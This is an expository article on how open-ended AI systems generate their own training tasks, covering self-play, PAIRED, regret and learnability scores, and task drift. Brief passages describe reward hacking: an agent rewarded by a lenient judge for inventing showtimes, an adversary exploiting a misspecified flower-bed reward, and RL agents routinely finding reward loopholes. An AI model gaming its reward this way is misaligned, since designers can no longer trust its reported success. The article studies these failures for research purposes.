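# Designer control over the goals and tasks that open-ended AI systems set for themselves

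## How a system can set its own tasks, and what the designer still decides

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new tasks, behaviours or designs instead of working through a fixed list. Some of these systems generate the tasks they train on. For example, one neural network may design mazes for another to cross, an agent may write its own goals in English, or a language model may write programming problems and then try to solve them. The designers no longer pick each task, but they still decide what the system can propose, what earns reward and what counts as success. Even so, the resulting tasks may differ from the ones they would have picked.

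Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. When a language model answers a maths question, the episode has only one action. The state is the question, the action is the whole answer, and the reward is given once, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

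A task in this setting has a starting situation, a goal, and a test of whether the agent reached the goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. ("Autotelic" agents generate and pursue their own goals.) A system that invents goals therefore needs a way to get the progress function as well as the description.

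Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate why a designer might let a system set its own tasks with the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can lie in a great many arrangements, the developers may not know beforehand which ones are typical, and specifying them all by hand takes time and is prone to error. For language models, another reason is the worry that good human-written training data is running out, which is the starting point of *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). A fixed set of tasks is also limiting because training on it cannot expose weaknesses in domains it omits, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

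In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) framed the safety of open-ended systems as a tension between creativity and control. They asked whether designers can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe, and if so, how. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system changes, so designers have to keep updating it.

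### One round of the loop

For example, a language model might practise reading code. The proposer, the component that generates tasks, writes a short Python function and an input, and the task is to predict what the program prints. The coding experiments in *Survive or Collapse* (2026) use tasks of this form. A gate, a filter on proposals, runs the program and discards the task if the program crashes. The learner then attempts the task, perhaps eight times, and a success detector compares each prediction with the real output. Finally, in the update, the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. In many systems it also adjusts the proposer, using a reward that depends on how well the learner did.

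Suppose three of the eight attempts succeeded. The solve rate p is then 3/8, and a common proposer reward, p(1 − p), is about 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25. The reward is zero for tasks that the learner always or never solves. The next round begins with a slightly different learner and, ideally, slightly harder tasks. This sequence of tasks is called the curriculum. The proposer and learner may be separate networks or one model in two roles. Training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents is usually called "self-play".

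### Where the designer decides

Yang and colleagues place training methods on a scale from L0 to L4. At L0, people supply an answer or judgement for every training item. L4 is an idealised loop in which tasks, rewards and policy all change together. At L3, the system generates its own tasks, but people still set the broad goals, constraints and initial conditions. These human contributions enter the loop described above at five places.

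The task space is the set of tasks the proposer can express. In PAIRED, the maze-building method of Dennis and colleagues, the designers write a navigation environment and leave the positions of the obstacles as free parameters. The proposer can arrange the obstacles in any pattern, but it can't set a different kind of task, such as sorting parcels. When a proposer writes programs or English sentences, the space is too large for anyone to survey, so the designer's control depends more on the other four places.

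The proposer also needs an objective, a prompt, or both. A proposer rewarded only when the learner fails drifts towards unsolvable noise, and one rewarded only when the learner succeeds drifts towards trivial tasks, so many systems use a reward like p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. A prompt lets designers describe the tasks they want in words. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) train a web-browsing agent on tasks from a prompted model. They prompt it for tasks that people could complete every time, that take three to seven steps, that need no login, and that a judge could check from the last three screenshots.

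The gate determines which proposals enter training. *Survive or Collapse* gives a reason to count it separately from the success test. With the gate off, training collapsed irreversibly regardless of the reward design.

The designer also decides how to test for success. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, which might be a proof checker, a set of program tests, or another language model with a list of criteria. Whoever chooses the evaluator therefore decides what the learner will get good at doing, or at least at appearing to do.

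The choice of starting model, and so of the data behind it, is the least visible of the five. Yu and colleagues asked several language models to generate 1,000 queries each without any examples, and the mix of queries differed markedly between models. On the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains, DeepSeek-V4 reached 12.0 and GPT-5.5 reached 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Prompting with a dataset of existing instructions raised the score to 29.1. So a designer who supplies no examples still influences the tasks by choosing the model, because its pretraining shapes what it generates.

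### Two stand-ins and two errors

Zhou and colleagues formalize the designer's problem. Let C be the true distribution of tasks, such as everything real users will ask of a web agent after release, and let R be the true reward, such as whether the agent completed the task to the user's satisfaction. Both are hidden during training, so the system trains on stand-ins, with Ĉ as the tasks from its proposer and R̂ as the verdicts of its success detector. The designer hopes that a policy that does better under Ĉ and R̂ will also do better under C and R.

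Write J(C, R) for a policy's average score on tasks from C when R does the grading. Designers care about J(C, R), while training raises J(Ĉ, R̂). Adding and subtracting J(Ĉ, R) splits the difference between them:

J(C, R) − J(Ĉ, R̂) = [J(C, R) − J(Ĉ, R)] + [J(Ĉ, R) − J(Ĉ, R̂)]

The left-hand bracket changes only the tasks and keeps the true grading, so it measures the effect of practising the wrong tasks. The right-hand bracket changes only the grader, so it measures the effect of wrong grading. In an invented example, an agent passes 80% of its practice tasks according to its own judge, an accurate grader would pass 65% of the same attempts, and real users would be satisfied 40% of the time. Of the 40-point gap between the agent's own pass rate and user satisfaction, 15 points come from grading and 25 from the choice of tasks. Designers can estimate the 15 points by marking a sample of attempts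 themselves, but estimating the 25 requires some knowledge of C, which marking doesn't provide.

Zhou and colleagues ran into both errors. Given only the name of a website, their proposer asked the agent to find a cinema on OpenStreetMap and report its current showtimes, which OpenStreetMap does not contain. It did this even though the prompt had said that people should be able to complete every task. The researchers also tried having a language model write a small checking program for each task, but the programs often required the agent to end up at a web address that did not exist. This made most tasks impossible to learn, however well the agent browsed. Another grader, which scored every step, was too generous.

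These errors can compound. An impossible task mostly wastes computation if the judge is strict, but a lenient judge will reward the agent for making up showtimes.

### Asymmetric self-play

The loop predates language models that can write tasks. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) built an early form in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, with two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts and then issues a stop action. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets, and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "undo" version, Bob starts from that state and must restore the original one. For example, in one test environment, a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice might open the door and turn off the light, and Bob then has to turn the light back on and shut the door.

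Alice proposes a task by performing it, which largely removes the need for a gate: in the repeat version, somebody has just shown that the task is possible. The rewards handle difficulty. With t_A and t_B for the steps each takes, and γ for a scaling constant,

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Bob runs out of time, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. In an 80-step episode, if Alice takes 10 steps on a task and Bob fails it, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60γ. If she takes 30 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 50 and she earns only 20γ. If she takes 10 steps and Bob completes the task in 12, she earns just 2γ. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete, and that task gets harder as Bob improves.

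The self-play was practice for a target task that the researchers had chosen: turn on the light, open the door and reach a flag on the other side. Bob learned it in far fewer target episodes than an agent without the self-play. But the benefit depended on how the practice episodes began. The target task always begins with the light off, so the agent has to know how to turn it on. When only 30% of practice episodes began with the light off, the undo version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. Alice usually found the light on and learned to turn it off, so Bob had to turn it on in the undo version and off in the repeat version. The reward formulas were the same in both versions, but Ĉ had moved towards C in the undo version and away from it in the repeat version.

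A subtler problem was that Alice might not set a wide range of tasks. For environments with finitely many states and policies stored as lookup tables, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at equilibrium Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest expected steps. That guarantee does not hold for neural networks. In a simulation of a swimming worm, Alice settled on a preferred direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. R_A does not reward variety, so Alice gains more from one kind of task that Bob finds very hard than from a range of moderately hard ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices and penalising them for resembling one another. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a cruder method, a hand-crafted penalty on goals that the designers consider undesirable.

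### Four kinds of task drift

Task drift occurs when the tasks a system proposes move away from those the designer would want it to practise. There are at least four kinds, and a check that detects one can miss the others or make them worse.

Some tasks are invalid because the question contradicts itself, omits a condition, or has no definite answer. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a language model writes maths questions and another answers them, with the majority answer treated as correct. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model judge them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter keeps questions on which the learner's answers agree moderately, but only 27.64% of the round-five questions it kept were valid. This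 is plausibly because invalid questions produce varied answers, much as hard ones do. Invalid questions also lowered performance. Training on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, gave an average score of 46.54 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 49.91 when the researchers first repaired the invalid ones.

Designers have worked longest on the problem of unsuitable difficulty. Many language-model systems score each attempt relative to the average of the other attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the attempts provide no training signal. A task that suited the learner in an early round may also be too easy a few rounds later, because the learner has improved.

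A checker can confirm that a task's solution is correct, and a solve rate measures how hard the task is, but neither measures whether the task is worth practising. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares proposer rewards in a coding loop and also tests the learner on mathematics. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty gave a mean maths accuracy of 47.7%, about the same as the 48.0% from training only the learner. Rewarding it for tasks that push the learner's weights in the same direction as 32 reference maths problems gave 50.4%. The standard deviation across three runs was 2.9 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the 32 problems are in effect a tiny sample of C, so this reward contains information about C that a solve rate does not.

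Unlike the other three, loss of variety cannot be detected by looking at a single task. Each question may be sound, suitably hard and relevant, yet the system learns little from the hundredth copy. Li and colleagues found that three question types made up 59.5% of a round-five sample of R-Zero's filtered questions. R-Zero penalises repetition but detects it by word overlap, so rewording alone split the most common type into 22 apparently separate clusters. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which also studies R-Zero, finds that the variety of the proposer's questions stagnates early in training and that standard diversity measures do not detect this.

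## PAIRED: an adversary that builds mazes for a learner

In asymmetric self-play, Alice sets tasks by acting in an environment the designers have already built. Dennis and colleagues let the proposer build the environment as well, and they call the general problem unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an underspecified environment, in which some features are free parameters, and the system sets those parameters as the learner trains. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, compare such an environment to a level editor. Each setting of the parameters, written θ, produces one complete environment, or "level". For example, θ might give the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze, or the forces that push on a simulated robot's joints.

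This means the designer doesn't have to decide how common each kind of maze should be, but still picks the rule for choosing θ.

### Three rules for choosing a maze

The simplest rule is domain randomisation, which draws every parameter uniformly at random, regardless of the learner's ability. It has had some success in robotics, but in a maze environment it mostly scatters walls, which seldom form corridors.

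A minimax adversary is a network that learns to choose the θ on which the learner scores lowest. Unlike random choice, it adapts to the learner. But a maze with the goal walled off gives the lowest possible score, so the adversary learns to build impossible mazes, from which the learner learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues propose choosing the θ with the highest regret. Regret is the best return that any policy could achieve in an environment minus the return that the learner gets there:

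Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here π is the learner's policy, π′ ranges over all policies, and U(π, θ) is the total reward that π collects in environment θ, with a slight discount on later rewards. An impossible maze has zero regret because even the best policy earns no reward there. A maze that the learner already crosses as fast as possible also has zero regret.

In decision theory, all three rules are ways to choose when the probabilities are unknown. Laplace treated every possibility as equally likely, Wald prepared for the worst case, and Savage minimised the largest possible regret.

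Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every new maze, which nobody has. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains a second agent as a substitute for that policy.

### One round of PAIRED

PAIRED has three networks. The protagonist is the learner that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is a second learner, and the adversary is the proposer. In the maze experiments, a round goes as follows:

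1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 15 × 15 tiles. A border of walls leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles free. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one per move.
2. The protagonist attempts the maze several times. It sees only a 5 × 5 patch of tiles and the direction it is facing. If it reaches the goal at step M of an episode of at most T steps, it earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. Otherwise it earns zero.
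3. The antagonist attempts the same maze several times for the same reward.
4. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. A reinforcement learning update adjusts each network. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the regret with a minus sign.

The protagonist can't change the antagonist's score, so it can lower the regret only by scoring higher itself. In some runs, Dennis and colleagues instead trained both agents on the plain maze reward and used regret only to train the adversary. Those agents learned to solve longer mazes. The researchers suspect this is because regret is a noisy signal, since it varies with the other agent's luck.

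As an invented example, take T = 250 and three mazes.

| Maze | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.82 (50 steps) | 0.82 (50 steps) | 0 |
| Corridors | 0 (fails) | 0.64 (100 steps) | 0.64 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 (impossible) | 0 (impossible) | 0 |

Domain randomisation picks each maze a third of the time. A minimax adversary never picks the open room. At first, the corridors and the walled-off goal are equally good choices for it, because the protagonist scores zero in both. Once the protagonist starts to solve the corridors, only the walled-off goal keeps the protagonist's score at zero. An adversary that maximises regret picks the corridors. When the protagonist can cross them in 100 steps too, the regret for that maze falls to zero and the adversary has to find another.

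If the adversary could also build a longer maze that only the antagonist solves, in 200 steps, the antagonist would earn 0.28 and the regret would be 0.28. The corridors would still earn the adversary more. Because faster solutions earn more, regret is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As with Alice's reward, this makes the tasks start easy and get harder.

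### The two theorems

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, a policy that minimises worst-case regret succeeds in every environment where success is possible (Theorem 1). Every outcome must count as either a success or a failure. The gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either class. And there must be a single policy that succeeds wherever any policy can.

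To prove this, call the gap C. A policy that solves every solvable maze may be slower than the best policy for a given maze, but it always loses less than C, because its result is in the same class as the best one. A policy that fails a solvable maze loses at least C there. So a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret cannot fail a solvable maze.

Neither of the other rules has this property. In one of the paper's examples, policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Preparing for the worst case selects A, which never succeeds. In another example, one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, and five others each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. If 75 counts as a success, only the steady policy always succeeds, but maximising the average selects one of the others, which each average 80. Minimising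 worst-case regret selects the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

The reward in the maze experiments does not meet the second assumption, however. Successes earn from 0.1 to almost 1, so two successes can differ by about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy that takes a slow route through an easy maze can therefore have more regret than one that fails to finish a very long maze. A flat, undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal would satisfy the assumption, but it would remove the adversary's incentive to begin with easy mazes.

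Theorem 2 covers the case where training reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which none of the three networks can do better by changing only its own policy. If the adversary and antagonist also could not do better against the protagonist by changing their policies together, then the protagonist has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its worst-case regret is as small as possible. Without this second assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist scores at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. That guarantee is weak if the antagonist can't solve the hard mazes either.

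Even a minimax regret policy can leave room for improvement. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) consider two T-shaped mazes with the goal at opposite ends of the crossbar. The agent cannot tell the mazes apart. It earns 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away from it. Guessing earns 0 on average, but the best policy for either maze earns 1, so a regret of 1 remains however long the agent trains. Ordinary mazes in the same task space have a regret of at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep proposing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, instead of ordinary mazes, where it could still improve.

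### Tests in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a minimax adversary, which they built by removing the antagonist. As training went on, the shortest route through PAIRED's mazes grew longer, and its protagonists solved longer mazes than agents trained with the other methods.

The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on layouts that people had designed to be hard. For each method, they ran 50 trials on each layout, ten from each of five training runs.

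| Test layout | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The 18% is nine successes in 50 trials, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. But PAIRED was also well ahead on a third hard layout, which had sixteen rooms. On easier tests, such as mazes with an unfamiliar number of walls, all the methods did fairly well.

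The target tasks somewhat influenced training, because Dennis and colleagues chose the training settings for these tests using validation layouts that included a different maze and a different labyrinth. In the notation of the previous section, a little information about C entered through the choice of settings, even though the adversary was never given a hand-made maze.

The other experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints at every time step. For the first 300 iterations, the researchers capped these torques at a fraction of the robot's own strength, rising from 0.1 to 1.0, and after that added no further limits. The minimax adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also made hopping harder, but it got no reward for making hopping impossible, and the protagonist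 kept collecting reward. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED policies held up better than the minimax ones.

In this experiment the adversary saw only the time step, and both agents received the same torques. The difference between their scores estimates regret only if both agents face the same task. An adversary that could observe the robot might learn to tell the agents apart and push the protagonist harder than the antagonist, which would inflate the measured regret. Agents trained by reinforcement learning routinely find loopholes in their reward functions, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases.

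### When training falls short of equilibrium

None of these results show that the networks reach an equilibrium. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) stress that the theory does not guarantee that they will, and their car-racing experiments show what can happen when they don't. The adversary drew a track by placing up to 12 control points, and the agents learned to drive a lap from camera images. PAIRED's tracks became simpler over time because the adversary could earn regret from simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

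Mediratta and colleagues traced the same failure in more detail. Early tracks set the protagonist back, and it never recovered. The antagonist kept doing well on very simple tracks, so regret on those tracks stayed high and the adversary had no incentive to draw harder ones. After five million steps the protagonist still could not drive round simple circular tracks, although the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, could. The adversary was succeeding by the regret measure even though its tracks had become easier instead of harder.

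The adversary also has a hard learning problem. It makes dozens of placements before it receives any reward, and the reward depends on two agents that are also changing. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) calls the difficulty of training the teacher the "Achilles' heel" of methods like PAIRED. In maze runs by Mediratta and colleagues, the adversary settled on a narrow set of designs early in training, and its mazes became sparser over time.

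A weak antagonist causes a failure that is harder to notice. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible maze, although the true regret may be large. This could easily happen with a new kind of obstacle, because both agents train on the same levels and neither will have seen it before. The adversary then gets no reward for introducing it. Dennis and colleagues had worried that an antagonist might get stuck and limit how complex the mazes could become. They tried replacing the fixed antagonist with whichever agent was currently doing best, and with the best of a larger population, but both versions did worse than the original. They suggest that the changes prevented the coordination between adversary and antagonist that Theorem 2 requires.

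PAIRED did less well in later comparisons than in the original one. Jiang and colleagues generated mazes at random, estimated the learner's regret on them without an antagonist, and kept those with the highest estimates for repeated training. In well under 250 million training steps, this method outperformed the original PAIRED results after 3 billion.

Mediratta and colleagues retrained PAIRED with a budget of 25 walls and tested it on twelve layouts. It solved 24% of trials on average, including 27% on Labyrinth and none on Maze, while a version of the replay method averaged 64%. They then rewarded all three networks for keeping their choices varied and trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. These changes raised PAIRED's average to 59%, with 77% on Labyrinth and 26% on Maze. Regret can therefore produce a useful curriculum in these mazes, but in these runs the designers had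 to add further rules.

### What the designers still fix

The maze adversary decides where things go and little else. Dennis and colleagues fixed:

- the size of the grid and its border
- the objects that the adversary can place, and the limit of 50 walls
- what the agents can see and do
- the goal of reaching a marked tile, and the reward for reaching it
- the adversary's objective, which is regret.

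PAIRED has no separate step that filters out impossible mazes. The adversary can still build one, and the agents will then spend a round on it, but the adversary earns no regret reward for it.

Small decisions about how the adversary places objects can have large effects. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that moved through the grid tile by tile and chose whether to put the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. This version could fill every tile with a wall, so its task space was at least as large. But the mazes that its protagonists solved had an average shortest route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version described above. This is probably because an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Neither agent can solve them, so the regret is always zero and the adversary gets no signal to improve.

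The task space also limits what the training can be useful for. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the free parameters do not match the environments in which people will use the agent, the method can't be expected to prepare it for them. They consider choosing the parameters well an open research problem. The kind of task also stays the same throughout. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues observe in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* that earlier work on unsupervised environment design varied the levels but kept the task fixed.

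### Regret inherits errors in the reward

Both terms in the regret formula are sums of the reward the designer wrote. If that reward is wrong, the regret is wrong too, and the regret determines which mazes the learner sees.

In another invented example, the designer lets the adversary place flower beds. The agents should walk round them, but the designer forgets to penalise walking across. In one maze the way across takes 20 steps and the way round takes 100. With T = 250, the protagonist goes round and earns 0.64, while the antagonist walks across and earns about 0.93, so the estimated regret is 0.29. Under the reward the designer intended, which counts walking across as a failure, the protagonist has already done as well as possible and its regret is zero.

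The adversary therefore earns reward for building shortcuts through flower beds, and can keep doing so until the protagonist learns to trample the flowers too. Domain randomisation would use the same faulty reward but would produce such mazes only by chance. With PAIRED, the error starts in R̂, the reward used in training, and spreads to Ĉ, the distribution of practice tasks.

When the reward is right, this focus on revealing mazes helps. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse might learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. With domain randomisation, it learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. With methods related to PAIRED, which replay or edit mazes that have high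 estimated regret, 1% was enough for it to learn the right goal. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those rare mazes came up more often in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, though, that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes, and they acknowledge that it may not be. Designers are most likely to have made a mistake in these cases. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers check a reward function against the situations they have thought of, and that the same reward may produce unwanted behaviour in new ones. An adversary that builds environments keeps supplying new situations.

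A stronger antagonist would improve the estimate of regret but might make this problem worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often score higher on a faulty reward and lower on the true one. A stronger antagonist is probably also better at finding loopholes, and each loophole it finds before the protagonist does adds to the measured regret.

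## Regret and learnability estimates in a robot navigation test

PAIRED uses its antagonist as a substitute for the best policy on a level, because that policy is usually unknown. A program can find the shortest route through a small maze, but finding the best policy for a robot that steers by laser readings may take a separate training run for even one level. The best return also differs between levels, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so a low return may mean that the learner did badly or that the level is hard. They and others therefore replaced the antagonist with scores based on the learner's own predictions.

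### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised Level Replay, the method that outperformed PAIRED in the maze comparisons, keeps a buffer of the highest-scoring randomly generated levels so far. In each episode the learner gets either a new random level or one from the buffer. When choosing from the buffer, the method favours levels that have high scores or have not been used recently.

Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee for a version in which the learner trains only on replayed levels and attempts new ones just to score them. If the score is true regret and training reaches equilibrium, the learner has a minimax regret policy. Training on the new levels as well gives the learner more data but weakens the guarantee, because its worst-case regret may then exceed the minimum by up to 2B(1 − q), where q is the probability of replay and B is the range of possible returns. With returns between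 0 and 1 and q = 0.5, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, also edits the levels in the buffer. In its maze experiments, it starts with empty rooms. After the learner trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing walls, and keeps the new version if it scores highly. Over many edits, this can produce complex mazes that a random generator would rarely make. The method relies on a small change to a high-regret level usually giving another high-regret level, which would not happen if, for example, one added wall sealed off the goal.

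### Two scores built on value estimates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function alongside the policy. Its output V(o_t) predicts, from the observation at step t, how much reward the policy will still collect. The error in one step's prediction is

δ_t = R_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t)

where R_t is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. A positive δ_t means that the step went better than predicted.

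Positive Value Loss (PVL) adds up these errors over the rest of the episode and keeps only the positive totals:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k)

T is the length of the episode, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate "highly biased", because it depends on what the current policy happens to achieve. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) instead uses R_max, the highest return the learner has ever achieved on the level:

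MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

In an invented example, reaching the goal earns 1, failing earns 0, and γ = λ = 1. The learner solves level A every time, so its true regret on that level is 0. But the laser readings there resemble those in harder levels, so the value function predicts only 0.4 throughout. R_max is 1, and MaxMC is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The learner solves level B half the time, and the value function accurately predicts 0.5. The learner has never solved level C, although a better policy could, and the value function predicts 0.1.

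| Level | Solve rate | True regret | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

MaxMC ranks the three levels in the reverse order of their true regret. If the value estimates were accurate, with V equal to the solve rate p at every step, MaxMC would equal 1 − p, the true regret in this example, on any level the learner had solved at least once. PVL would average p(1 − p). Both scores therefore depend on how accurately the learner's value estimates predict its success.

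### The JaxNav test

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two scores in JaxNav, a simulator they built for the purpose. A robot half a metre wide has to cross an 11 × 11 metre map, where walls fill up to 60% of the one-metre cells. It receives laser range readings up to 6 metres away, its speed and the direction of the goal, and it chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. The reward is +4 for reaching the goal and −4 for a collision, with smaller terms that reward progress and penalise delay or closeness to obstacles. The task is closer to real robotics than a tile maze is, and it resembles the BARN Challenge, an annual contest for robots in tight spaces.

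The researchers ran their best agent trained with Prioritised Level Replay and MaxMC on random levels. They collected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on them again and compared the scores with the solve rates.

MaxMC had a slight positive correlation with the solve rate, which is the wrong direction for a regret estimate because true regret on solvable levels falls as the solve rate rises. MaxMC did not correlate with p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, which Rutherford and colleagues call learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside those it solved about half the time.

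Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimates, since the robot's sensors reveal only part of the map. The correlations come from a single trained agent, but the buffers provide broader evidence. Averaged over training, the levels in the Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL buffers had mean solve rates of 84% to 97%, so the learner was spending most of its practice on levels it could already solve. The buffer levels' mean learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25, hardly better than the average of about 0.01 for random levels.

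To test whether regret itself was at fault, the researchers built an oracle that scored levels by 1 − p and sampled only levels where the robot could reach the goal. On such levels the best policy always succeeds, so 1 − p is close to true regret. The oracle did very well, which suggests that training on high-regret levels is sound and the estimates are the problem. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly, because impossible levels have p = 0 and therefore score highest. The oracle worked because the designers supplied information about which levels were solvable, which the learner could not reliably estimate.

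### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), uses measured solve rates instead of value estimates. In single-robot JaxNav, it draws 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates, runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each, and measures the solve rate, p. The 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p) become the training set until the next round. The extra attempts involve no learning and run in parallel, so a training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL.

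The researchers took the formula p(1 − p) from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues and give three reasons for using it. First, p is the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the learner can still improve, so their product is a rough estimate of expected improvement. Second, Tzannetos and colleagues proved that in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Third, p(1 − p) is the variance of a result scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is.

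The formula can be derived from a simple case. Suppose a single number z controls the solve rate p through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), so a small change in z affects p most when p is 0.5 and hardly at all when p is close to 0 or 1.

The shape of the score matters somewhat. When the researchers gave the same score to every level with a solve rate p strictly between 0 and 1, the results were worse than with p(1 − p) but still better than those of the existing methods in JaxNav. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from leaving out levels that the learner always or never solves. Moving the score's peak from p = 0.5 to 0.6 gave slightly better results, and moving it to 0.99 gave poor ones.

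### Testing each method on its worst levels

Researchers usually test these methods on a few levels designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary and do not show how an agent does in its worst cases. They therefore sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every level, and selected the α% on which it did worst. For α = 1, this gives 100 levels, which may differ between agents. With only ten attempts, some levels look hard through bad luck, so they ran the agent again on the selected levels and reported the new solve rate.

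In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar averages over the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels for a wide range of α. Only the regret oracle matched SFL on both the worst levels and hand-designed ones. With four robots on a map, SFL outperformed all the other methods, and the existing regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels. In Minigrid, the tile-maze environment, most methods did about equally well on hand-made mazes, but SFL did best on the worst random ones.

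The test levels came from the same kind of random generator as the training levels, so the results measure only how reliable an agent is within the task space. Other researchers have since adopted the score, including in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses it to choose levels and cites Rutherford and colleagues' findings as the reason.

### A task decided by a coin toss

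Learnability is a stand-in for what a learner can gain from a task, and it can mislead when success depends on chance. For example, a level might have two identical doors, with the simulator choosing at random in each attempt which one leads to the goal. Every policy succeeds half the time, so the true regret is 0 and there is nothing to learn. But the learnability score, p(1 − p), is 0.25, the highest possible, and it stays there however long the learner trains. If the task space includes many such levels, they will fill the training set.

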